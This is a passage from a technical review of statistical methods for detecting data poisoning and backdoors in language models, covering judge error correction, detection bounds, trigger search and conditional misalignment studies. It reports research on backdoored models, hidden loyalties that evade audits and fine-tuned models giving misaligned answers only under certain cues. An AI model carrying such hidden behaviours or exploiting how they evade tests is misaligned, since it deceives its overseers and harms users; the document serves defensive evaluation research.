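The denominator, s − f, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator.

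Comparing a suspect model with a control adds another risk, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each misbehave in half of their replies, with a judge that classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches more true cases and raises more false alarms on the second model.

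Fiedler found a real case with biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

In a poisoning test, the two models may differ in more than the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning can change the length and format of replies, and a judge's errors may depend on both. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that testers can't generally carry a judge's error rates from one agent to another. Where the calibration data don't cover the agent under test, it recommends reporting a range of possible rates instead of a corrected figure. The people who label the calibration set also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge's estimated error rates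 then measure agreement with the labellers, not with the truth. A tester can correct for this if the labellers' error rates are known and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

### Reading probabilities and activations

Sampling records only whether each reply shows the behaviour, and when the behaviour is rare, almost none will. The underlying probability carries more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour, and compares three ways to estimate it. The first computes the probability of one specific harmful reply. This takes the least compute, a single pass through the model, but ignores every other wording. The second computes the probability of a keyword that indicates the behaviour, given the words before it. The third, repeated sampling,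 comes closest to measuring what a tester wants to know but takes far more compute.

A few queries usually account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low about a third of the time.

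This method can estimate how many failures to expect in use, even when the test found none. It assumes that queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution, so it can't account for a trigger that the test never included.

Activations can reveal changes that replies don't show. Clarke and colleagues found such a change in a student model that never answered in German. But a bound on an activation shift doesn't naturally convert to a rate of misbehaviour. The tester has to calibrate it, for example by adding known amounts of the shift to a clean model and recording how its answers change. If even a large shift doesn't change the answers, that activation measure provides little information about the behaviour.

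### The smallest share a score can detect

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a general formula for how much a readout can detect. The paper is about models that trained on some of the questions later used to test them. A tester scores m test items, for instance by how well the model predicts their text, to find out whether the model trained on any of them.

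Let P0 be the distribution of results for unseen items and P1 the distribution for seen ones. If the model saw a share α of the test items in training, the result for a randomly chosen item has the distribution

(1 − α)P0 + αP1.

Here α is the share of test items that the model saw in training, not the share of the training data that those items made up. If a model saw every test item, α is 100%, even if those items made up only a millionth of its training data.

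How well any test can work depends on the separability of the two distributions, ρ:

ρ² = the average of (P1/P0 − 1)² over unseen items.

If seen and unseen items give the same results, ρ is zero. It is large if seen items often give results that are rare among unseen ones. Shihab and colleagues prove that for every possible test,

false-positive risk + false-negative risk ≥ 1 − ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

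When α is small, the right-hand side depends almost entirely on αρ√m. If that product is close to zero, no test does much better than guessing. For example, if m = 400, ρ = 0.5 and α = 5%, the product is 0.5, and no test with a 5% false-positive risk can have more than about 32% power.

Most tests reduce each result to a single score and average the scores. The score's efficacy, e, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. It can never exceed ρ. If a share α of the items have been seen, the average over the whole test moves by αe standard deviations. The standard error of that average is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift amounts to αe√m standard errors. A one-sided 5% test needs a shift of 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486 standard errors for 80% power. The smallest detectable share is therefore about

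α = 2.486 / (e√m).

With 400 items, the bound is about 25% for a score with an efficacy of 0.5 and about 6% for one with an efficacy of 2. The tester would need 6,400 items to reach 6% with the weaker score.

These figures assume that the tester knows the average score of unseen items exactly. If the tester estimates it from n₀ clean control items, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). With 250 control items, the number Shihab and colleagues used, the smallest detectable shares rise to about 40% and 10%. Repeated replies to the same item count as a single result.

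Shihab and colleagues didn't study planted behaviours, so applying their formula here is an inference. α would be the share of test prompts on which the poison changes the model's response, P0 would describe the control model's results, and P1 the poisoned model's results on affected prompts. If the score is yes or no, the control model shows the behaviour at a rate b, and the poisoned model always shows it on affected prompts, then the efficacy is √((1 − b)/b). That is about 10 when b is 1%, and 3.2 for Qwen's 8.9% preference for wolves. If clean models never show the behaviour, as with the attacker's web address, the efficacy is infinite and one occurrence is enough to detect the poisoning.

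### Where the formula failed

A tester can rearrange the formula to find the number of items a test needs, which is (2.486/(αe))². Shihab and colleagues checked this on twelve combinations of a small language model and a source of text. They trained each model further on a random half of the texts, so that the seen and unseen halves differed only by chance. For the nine combinations that passed their validity checks, the formula gave between 14 and 72 items, which should have produced 80% power. The measured power was lower in all nine, between 1% and 74%.

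They suspect that the normal (Gaussian) approximation in the formula is poor for such small samples and that their significance test was too cautious, but they did not separate the two causes. Simulating the planned test by repeatedly drawing scores from the control items worked better. For eight of the nine combinations, the simulation gave larger sample sizes, which had 79% to 92% power. For the ninth, it never reached the target and gave no sample size. The formula had given 22 items for that combination, which had only 1% power. A tester who trusted the formula there would almost certainly have got a null result while believing that the test was adequate.

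### Matched controls and positive controls

A tester can estimate e in the formula only from items whose status is known. The clean items have to match the seen ones in everything except whether the model was trained on them. In an earlier experiment, Shihab and colleagues drew the two groups from different sources, and a classifier that read only the texts could tell them apart with an AUROC of about 0.95. A large difference between the model's scores on the two groups would therefore have been weak evidence of what it remembered.

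They then trained a small model, Pythia-160m, on question-and-answer items in four forms. For each of five random seeds, they also trained a matched control model on the same background text without these items. The table gives the effect on the score minus the change in the control. The last column gives the result of the formula for 400 items, using that effect as the efficacy.

| What the model trained on | Effect, in standard deviations | Smallest detectable share of 400 items |
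|---|---|---|
| Exact items | 1.01 | 12% |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.70 | 18% |
| Items with shuffled words | 0.44 | 28% |
| Answers only | −0.01 | None |

Before the subtraction, training on answers alone seemed to have an effect of 0.19. The control models had changed by about as much, so this was drift from the extra training. Without the control models, the researchers could have reported an effect that wasn't there, or missed a real one if the drift had gone in the opposite direction.

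The answers-only result also shows why a null result needs a positive control. These models were known to have trained on the answers, but the readout did not detect this. With an efficacy near zero, the test would give a null result even if the model had seen the answer to every item, so a null result alone cannot distinguish such a model from a clean one.

A positive control should also resemble the behaviour the tester wants to exclude. Someone who calibrated the readout on exact copies would expect to detect a share of 12%, but would need 18% if the model had seen paraphrases. (The comparison is approximate because only 138 of the 200 items had usable paraphrases.) A model that names an owl in every answer is a poor positive control for a preference that makes owl answers only five percentage points more common. A tester can weaken the control by mixing its replies with a clean model's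 in known proportions, then find the smallest proportion that the readout detects. This measures how small an effect the readout can detect at that sample size, but it doesn't show what dose of poison would produce such an effect.

### A tester who knows the secret

Conditions are rarely as favourable as in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which presents a backdoor that dataset owners could use to prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. Poisoned texts in the dataset lead the model to associate the two, although the secret sequence never appears in the training data.

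To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's ℓ most likely next tokens. Because the response is random, a model that never saw the poison ranks any given token that highly with probability ℓ/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 49,136 and ℓ = 20, this is about one in 2,500. The number of matches for such a model therefore follows a binomial distribution with a known rate, so the owner doesn't need a control model to estimate how many matches would occur by chance.

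Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. With four secrets and five tokens in each response, the test on the largest model gave a p-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, which is the probability that a model not trained on the data would produce at least that many matches. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

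Other readouts of a model of this size were far weaker. Min-K% Prob, which uses the least likely tokens in a text, gave a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁶ on the secret sequences and 0.02 on 1,000 ordinary training texts. A test based on the model's average prediction error gave 0.87 on the ordinary texts, which is no evidence of training even though the model had trained on them.

A failure to detect the secret would be weaker evidence than this extreme p-value. If none of the 20 response tokens had been among the 20 most likely, the 95% upper bound on the share of response tokens that the model ranks that highly would be 14%, even if the tokens were independent. The bound would also apply only to these four secrets. The model gave the secret response only to the secret prompt, not to ordinary text or other random tokens, so a tester without the prompt would not have seen it.

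A high-ranked token may also never appear in ordinary use, since even the twentieth most likely token can have a tiny probability. This doesn't matter for proving that a model trained on a dataset, but a safety tester would still want to know how often the model produces the response.

### When the student learns a related trait

A tester who knows which trait an attacker meant to plant can still test for the wrong one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained student models on numbers, code and other output from a teacher model that was unrelated to its trait. They then measured each student's preference for 30 possible traits instead of only the teacher's. Across colours, animals and cities in five open models, they tested 900 combinations of teacher trait and training setup. In 678 of them (75.3%), the probability of some other trait grew by a larger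 factor than the probability of the teacher's trait. In 508 of those, the other trait was closely related to the teacher's, such as another shade of red.

In one example, the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion. After training, the student gave 82.87% of the probability among the 30 colours to scarlet, 17.03% to red and 0.0014% to vermilion. Before training, blue had 88%. A test that measured only the probability of vermilion would have found almost nothing, although the student's favourite colour had changed from blue to scarlet.

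The result also depends on the choice of scale. Zhao and Zhong mainly report the gain in log-probability, which measures how many times more likely an answer has become. By that measure, red gained the most from the vermilion teacher, but scarlet ended with the highest probability. A very unlikely answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be rare. Neither measure gives the frequency of sampled answers, because both use the probability of one exact spelling. The untrained model gives lowercase "blue" a probability of only 0.02%, yet that is most of the probability it gives to the 30 listed answers.

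A confusion matrix can catch effects like these. The tester trains one student for each of several traits and scores every student on every trait, with a row for each student and a column for each trait measured. A simple model of the score in row i and column j is

score = μ + r_i + c_j + γ × [i = j] + noise,

where [i = j] is 1 on the diagonal, where the student's score is for its own teacher's trait, and 0 elsewhere. The overall average is μ. The row term r_i covers a student that scores high on everything, and the column term c_j covers a trait that rises or falls in all students. Early in one experiment, for example, blue became less likely in 29 of 30 students, whatever colour their teachers loved. The remaining term, γ, measures how much more the students gained on their own teachers' traits than these general changes explain.

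γ can be zero even when the students have learned a great deal. If the vermilion teacher produces a preference for scarlet, the gain falls outside the diagonal and lowers γ, so the tester should examine the whole matrix. Zhao and Zhong sorted traits into groups, such as shades of red or cities in one region, and removed the row and column averages. With the diagonal left out, gains were larger within groups than between them in all 30 training setups. This shows that the teacher's trait affected the students in ways the diagonal doesn't measure.

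A full matrix needs many training runs, so it suits a developer who is checking a training method. Someone with a single suspect model has only one row and needs control models to estimate the column effects. Asking that model about all 30 colours loosens the bound comparatively little. With 1,000 clean replies per colour, correcting for 30 tests raises it from 0.30% to 0.64%. Testers can also use the untrained model to help choose which traits to include. Zhao and Zhong recorded how the teacher's instruction changed its activations, added a scaled-down version of that change to the untrained student, and noted which answers became more likely. In twelve setups, the correlation between these predictions and the actual gains ranged from 0.35 to 0.81.

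### Shifts that never reach the output

Some readouts detect changes in probability too small for a tester to see in the replies. Whether these changes count as the planted behaviour depends partly on how many replies the model will give. Suppose poisoning raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a billion to one in a million. A test of 1,000 replies would almost certainly find nothing. Over a billion queries, the poisoned model would give about 1,000 harmful replies and the clean one about one. Jones and colleagues make the same point with a formula. If pᵢ is the probability that query i produces a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n), which can be high even when each pᵢ is low.

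Some systems always choose the most likely token instead of sampling. In these systems, a harmful token ranked second never appears, however often people ask the same question. A different prompt or further training could still move it into first place, much as reinforcement learning on clean data revived the nearly absent backdoors in Zhang's experiments. A developer who plans to train a model further therefore has reason to care about probability shifts that are harmless for now.

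All training changes a model's probabilities, and a sensitive enough readout will show a difference between any two models. If every such difference counted as a planted behaviour, no model would pass. Comparing against a matched control removes the drift that any training causes, but a difference due to the poison can still be too small to matter.

It seems best to separate the claim that poison affected the model from claims about the model's behaviour. A shift in probabilities or activations, measured against a proper control, is evidence that poison affected the model. A claim about behaviour should concern the output, with a margin based on how many harmful replies would be tolerable over the model's expected use. In the example above, a tester could reasonably report that poisoning had changed the model and still disagree with a colleague about whether 1,000 harmful replies in a billion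 are too many.

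## Ruling out a behaviour whose trigger is unknown

A backdoored model can pass a test of any size if none of the prompts contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in a share q of the test prompts, and the model shows the planted behaviour in a share s of its replies to those prompts and never otherwise. The behaviour then appears in a share q × s of all replies, and a clean test bounds only that product. For n clean replies to independent prompts, the rule of three gives

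qs ≤ 3/n, and therefore s ≤ 3/(nq).

The bound on s is useful only if nq, the expected number of triggered prompts in the test, is greater than 3. Take a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 100,000 and a test of 10,000 prompts. A clean result limits qs to 0.03%, but nq is only 0.1, so the bound on s is 3,000%, which excludes nothing. Even if the behaviour appears every time the trigger does, the test will reveal it with a probability of only

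1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 = 9.5%.

A 95% chance would take about 300,000 prompts. Drawing more replies to the same 10,000 prompts can't raise the chance above 9.5%.

The trigger may also be far more common in use than in testing. Pallakonda and colleagues used any date from a certain year onwards as the trigger. In a test that uses the real date before that year, q is zero, but from that year on, every conversation contains the trigger. Similarly, an attacker who knows a secret trigger phrase can type it as often as they want.

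Testers can raise q by guessing what the trigger might be. If a tenth of the 10,000 prompts contain dates several years in the future, q is 10% for any trigger those dates activate, and a clean result limits s to 0.3%. The result gives no comparable bound for a trigger the testers didn't think of.

### Worst-case limits on testing

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be when a trigger is rarer in tests than in use. A black-box tester sees only the model's outputs. The proofs compare a safe model with one that behaves identically except on triggered prompts, where its outputs are completely different. Triggered prompts make up a share q of the test and a share δ of real use. L is the extra harm per triggered prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

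A passive tester draws n prompts at random from the test distribution. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the harm in use, the average error for at least one of the two models is no less than

(δL/4) × (1 − q)^n.

If nq is at most 1/6, this bound is at least 5δL/24. The bound holds because, with probability (1 − q)^n, no test prompt contains the trigger. The two models then give the same replies, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both, although their true harms differ by δL. The errors for the two models therefore add up to at least δL, so the 4 in the formula could be a 2. If the trigger occurs in one test prompt in 100,000 (q) but a tenth of real prompts (δ), and L is 1, a test of 10,000 prompts (n) leaves an error of at least about 2.3 percentage points.

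An adaptive tester chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that no reply gives a hint about where they are. However the tester chooses, n prompts then include a trigger with probability at most nq, and the error is at least

(qL/4) × (1 − nq),

or 7qL/32 if nq is at most 1/8. The formula contains q instead of δ because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. In the example above, the guaranteed error is only about two in a million. The theorem shows that clever questioning can't find such a trigger any faster, but not that missing it would be costly.

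Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger rare in tests but common in use, even when the tester is adaptive. The model recognises its trigger with a function that nobody can reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can trigger the behaviour on every prompt, so δ is 1, while a tester with realistic computing power can do only negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes that such functions exist and that the tester cannot compute this one.

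A white-box tester can also look inside the model. Srivastava gives this tester a probe that flags triggered inputs, and measures its quality by Youden's J. To estimate the harm to within e, with a failure probability of η, the theorem asks for

18/(J²e²) × ln(12/η)

samples from the test distribution and as many from real use. For J = 0.8, an error of one percentage point and η = 5%, that is about 1.5 million of each.

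The white-box tester also gets prompts from real use, which the black-box testers lack, so the comparison doesn't show that looking inside the model helps. A black-box tester given those prompts could average the harm of the replies, and by a standard bound would need about 18,400 prompts. The proof also has a gap, because it estimates the harm of triggered replies as if every test sample carried information about it. If no test sample contains the trigger, the samples can't provide that estimate, however many there are.

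### Which real triggers are that hard to find

A secret string of random tokens, like those Bouaziz and colleagues used, comes closest to the worst case. But many real backdoors leak, meaning the behaviour sometimes appears without the trigger. The highest leak rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was 0.04% of answers on one type of task. At that rate, 10,000 independent answers on such tasks would have a 98% chance of including the attacker's command at least once, even if the tester knew nothing about the trigger.

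Triggers based on dates, file paths or types of task satisfy the passive theorem's assumptions if the test happens to leave them out, but they don't satisfy the adaptive theorem's, because they have meanings that a tester can list and search.

Data poisoning probably can't plant cryptographic backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites an argument by Kaneko that a poisoning procedure that teaches a model to recognise a trigger is a way of learning to recognise it. A trigger that is too hard to learn therefore can't enter through training data. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so a developer who trained a model on suspect data has less reason to worry about these backdoors than someone who downloaded a finished model from a stranger. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern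 worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

Some triggers arise without anyone designing them. As with the models that Nadaf studied, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can lead a model to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing in benign data, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that the mixture can hide the problem from ordinary tests.

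They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. In one condition there was no system prompt. In the other, a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data but requests nothing harmful. They trained three models for most mixtures and six for those with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

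| Model | No system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even with 5% insecure code, the coding prompt still produced some misaligned answers. In the product bound, s is 22.3% for GPT-4o with 20% insecure code. If one everyday prompt in 1,000 asked for this kind of format, a test of 1,000 everyday prompts would have an 80% chance of producing no misaligned answers triggered by the format.

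Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both the model's general tendencies and those tied to features of the training examples. Benign data suppresses the general change but can leave the feature-specific one in place. Clarke and colleagues gave a similar explanation for homeopathic learning, that clean data makes the trigger a better predictor of the planted behaviour.

The average misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but the rates for some questions followed a different pattern. On a question that told the model it could have a wish granted, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who relied on that question could have concluded that more insecure code made the model safer.

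The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. When harmful recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. On three selected questions that mentioned the sea or fish, it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time. The highest rate was for a message from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and the model gave no misaligned answers when the same message was about a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, matched the original model's.

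Training on benign data after the bad data left far less misaligned behaviour than mixing the two. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 benign chat examples. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% without the coding prompt and 0.41% with it, mostly on two of the eight questions.

One experiment overturned a published negative result. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found almost none with the original questions. But when they put each question inside a message about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The effect was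 much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

The cues that set off a hidden behaviour can be hard to predict, even for someone who knows the training data. The researchers tested inoculation prompts, which are system prompts that developers add during training to make bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 benign examples. The questions for those 90 answers shared an unusual formatting instruction, which acted as a trigger. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the trigger was present.

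The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten models trained with it called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of triggered replies when there was no system prompt. When the prompt was restored, the nine models for which the method had worked called themselves Hitler almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. With a prompt to be funny when roleplaying, the rate stayed at 0% in some models and reached 90% in others.

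Two changes to the training data weakened such effects in a different experiment, where models learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included written-out reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

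Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who doesn't know the misaligned data is unlikely to guess its cues. A developer who has the data can at least copy each dataset's formats and topics into the test prompts, which would have revealed the coding, fish and classroom effects. Conditions planted on purpose can be as hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) kept the number of exposures to poison constant as the poison share fell from 12.5% to about 3%. A hidden loyalty to a politician activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, but fixed audit prompts exposed it at most 3.3% of the time.

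### Searching tasks instead of phrases

If the trigger is a type of task, the list of candidates is short enough to search. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) do this in *Localize-and-Detect* by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. They built 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 benign examples from 20 tasks plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from one other task. The poisoned answers contained chosen content, such as a name, a year or a whole sentence.

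The method starts with 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model continues every prompt, and the method compares the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to each next token in that continuation. It shortlists the three tasks with the largest average differences. For each of these, it samples up to 90 replies from both models and searches for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's, ignoring phrases that repeat the prompt.

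The method reported the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and a wrong task for one. It was right for 61 of 108 models based on Qwen2.5-7B. Success depended mostly on how well the poison had worked. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies on the target task, and the method found the task for 45 of them. It found the task for only 11 of the other 55, where the planted content appeared less often. A model that inserts a planted name in half of its replies on some task would therefore probably go undetected.

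These rates also depend on the three tasks that Sun and colleagues chose to poison. When they specified the task to examine, the method detected 31 of 36 models poisoned on verse writing, but only 5 of 36 poisoned on long narratives, where the poisoning rarely worked.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. The method flagged none of the eight clean models in the main Llama run, which is consistent with a rate of up to 31%. In a larger set that included those eight, it flagged one of 30, which puts the upper bound at about 15%. That bound may be too low, because Sun and colleagues designed two of the filtering rules after examining false alarms on their clean models. The method flagged none of the six clean models they trained after finalising the rules, but six are too few to exclude a rate of 39%.

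The method depended on the shortlist. When the researchers searched all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Searching more tasks produced more coincidences, and ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model repeat certain phrases. One clean model, for example, kept writing "make sure" when it summarised dialogues.

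The method also needs the target task on its list of candidates. When Sun and colleagues removed it, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. Rewording the instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the new wording triggered the planted content less often.

Access to the models' internal activations didn't help when the models were compared with the base model. Activations put the target task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 models, while output probabilities did so for 73. When the models were compared with clean fine-tuned models, including one trained on the same task, activations put the target task in the top three for all 108. An auditor with a single suspect model would rarely have such a control, but a developer could train one.

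### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Other methods extract more information from each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt when ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. They steer the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the steering. If p(x) and r(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the original and the unsafe model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

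the average of h(x) × p(x)/r(x) over the sampled replies.

Importance sampling estimates how often the original model would write a harmful reply by sampling replies from an unsafe model and adjusting the count. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as one thousandth. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

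The method deals with behaviour that is rare because s is small. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, 74.0% of the questions had at least one harmful answer. Some of these may be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 on average would flag 63% of questions by mistake. Still, a single answer per question is clearly weak evidence about rare failures.

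Importance sampling doesn't help when q is small, because it estimates the risk of the prompt being tested, and without the trigger that risk may really be close to zero. The tester also has to know what kind of harm to steer towards, because if the unsafe model rarely writes the attacker's planted replies, a small sample will usually give an estimate of zero, even though the method is correct on average. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a question could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a close variant.

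The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in a test, can also miss a backdoor. They work if risk rises smoothly towards the extremes, but a backdoor causes a jump. Suppose a trigger occurs in one query in 100,000. A test of 900 queries has a 99.1% chance of containing no triggered query, in which case the ten riskiest would show no sign of the backdoor. The 90,000 queries that the forecast is meant to cover have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

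### Recovering the trigger from the model

A tester can also try to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, describes a scanner that relies on models memorising their poisoned examples. The scanner makes a model generate text, collects strings that recur, and tests each as a possible trigger. Sun and colleagues ran it on four models with explicit triggers. It detected two of them, whose triggers appeared in 288 and 316 of 510 generated texts. It flagged none of 18 task-poisoned models, which have no trigger phrase to recover.

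Models don't always reproduce memorised text so readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports 512 texts generated without a prompt by a model with a backdoor that makes it talk obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunings produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For the trigger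 "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and its top candidate was part of the trigger every time. The method flagged none of six clean models. If the 14 backdoors are independent, the true success rate for backdoors like these is at least 81%, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the false alarm rate on clean models could be as high as 39%.

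The rarity of the trigger doesn't matter because the method uses no test prompts, but the method has other limits. Khilar shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The experiments cover only models of up to about half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Because the method ranks single tokens, it also seems poorly suited to triggers that no single token identifies, such as a coding format or a type of task.

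## How far a bound carries to other training runs and models

A developer who finds no planted behaviour in a model might conclude that this model lacks the behaviour, that the training recipe seldom produces it, or that models in general resist this dose of poison. If the second conclusion is right, the next model trained on the same data with the same settings will probably be clean too. Extra prompts support only the first and narrowest conclusion, because they all test the same training run.

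### Counting runs instead of replies

A tester judging a training recipe has to count training runs. If r independent poisoning runs all fail, the 95% upper bound on the poisoning success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/r). The same formula applies to clean runs.

| Clean runs | Share of runs that may still acquire the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

Showing that the share is below 10% therefore takes 29 clean runs. This assumes the test would catch the behaviour in any affected run. Suppose the tester calls a run clean after 1,000 independent replies without an occurrence. A run with a true rate of 0.30% passes that test 5% of the time, so 29 clean runs rule out shares above 10.3% instead of 9.8%. The difference is small, so a moderate number of replies per run is usually enough.

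To draw a conclusion about models in general, the tester has to count models, or even model families. If the tester drew eight families at random and all were clean, up to 31% of families could still be susceptible. In practice, researchers test popular open models that fit on their hardware, and nobody can sample models that don't exist yet.

### Variation between runs and within them

Suppose the true rates of a recipe's runs have a standard deviation of σ. The tester trains R models and collects n independent replies from each. The variance of the average measured rate is

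σ²/R + w/(nR),

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the runs' true rates p. Collecting more replies shrinks only the part that contains n. Take an average rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, and three runs. With 1,000 replies per run, the standard error of the average is 5.80 points. With 100,000 replies per run it is still 5.77, whereas a fourth run with 1,000 replies would bring it down to 5.0.

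In a standard formula for two-stage sampling, the most efficient number of replies per run is √[(cost of a run ÷ cost of a reply) × w/σ²]. If a run costs as much as a million replies, that is about 2,800 replies per run in the example. Beyond that number, the money is better spent on another run.

With only three training runs, even the average success rate can remain almost unknown. In one of the agent experiments, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the success rates were 24.4%, about 48% and 83.5%. A standard 95% interval for the average, calculated from these three rates, extends below 0% and above 100%.

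A tester also has to decide what may vary between runs. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in subliminal learning came from the random seed the teacher used to generate the dataset, not from the seed used to train the student. Retraining on the same 10,000 number sequences would therefore have made the effect look more consistent than it was. A tester with one suspect dataset can reasonably keep it fixed, but a tester making a claim about a certain kind of teacher needs new datasets as well as new training seeds.

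### When runs learn everything or nothing

The average rate of a behaviour across training runs may not match the rate in any single model. Suppose one run in ten produces a model that always shows the behaviour, and the other nine produce models that never do. The average rate is 10%, but none of these models shows the behaviour in 10% of its replies.

If every training run produced the behaviour in 10% of replies, 50 replies from a single run would almost certainly include an occurrence. But if one run in ten always misbehaves and the rest never do, a tester who trains three models has a 73% chance of seeing nothing, however many replies they collect. Even a tester who catches an affected run may not get a statistically significant result. If they train ten poisoned models, of which one always misbehaves and nine never do, and ten controls that never do, an ordinary t-test on the averages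 gives a p-value of about 0.34.

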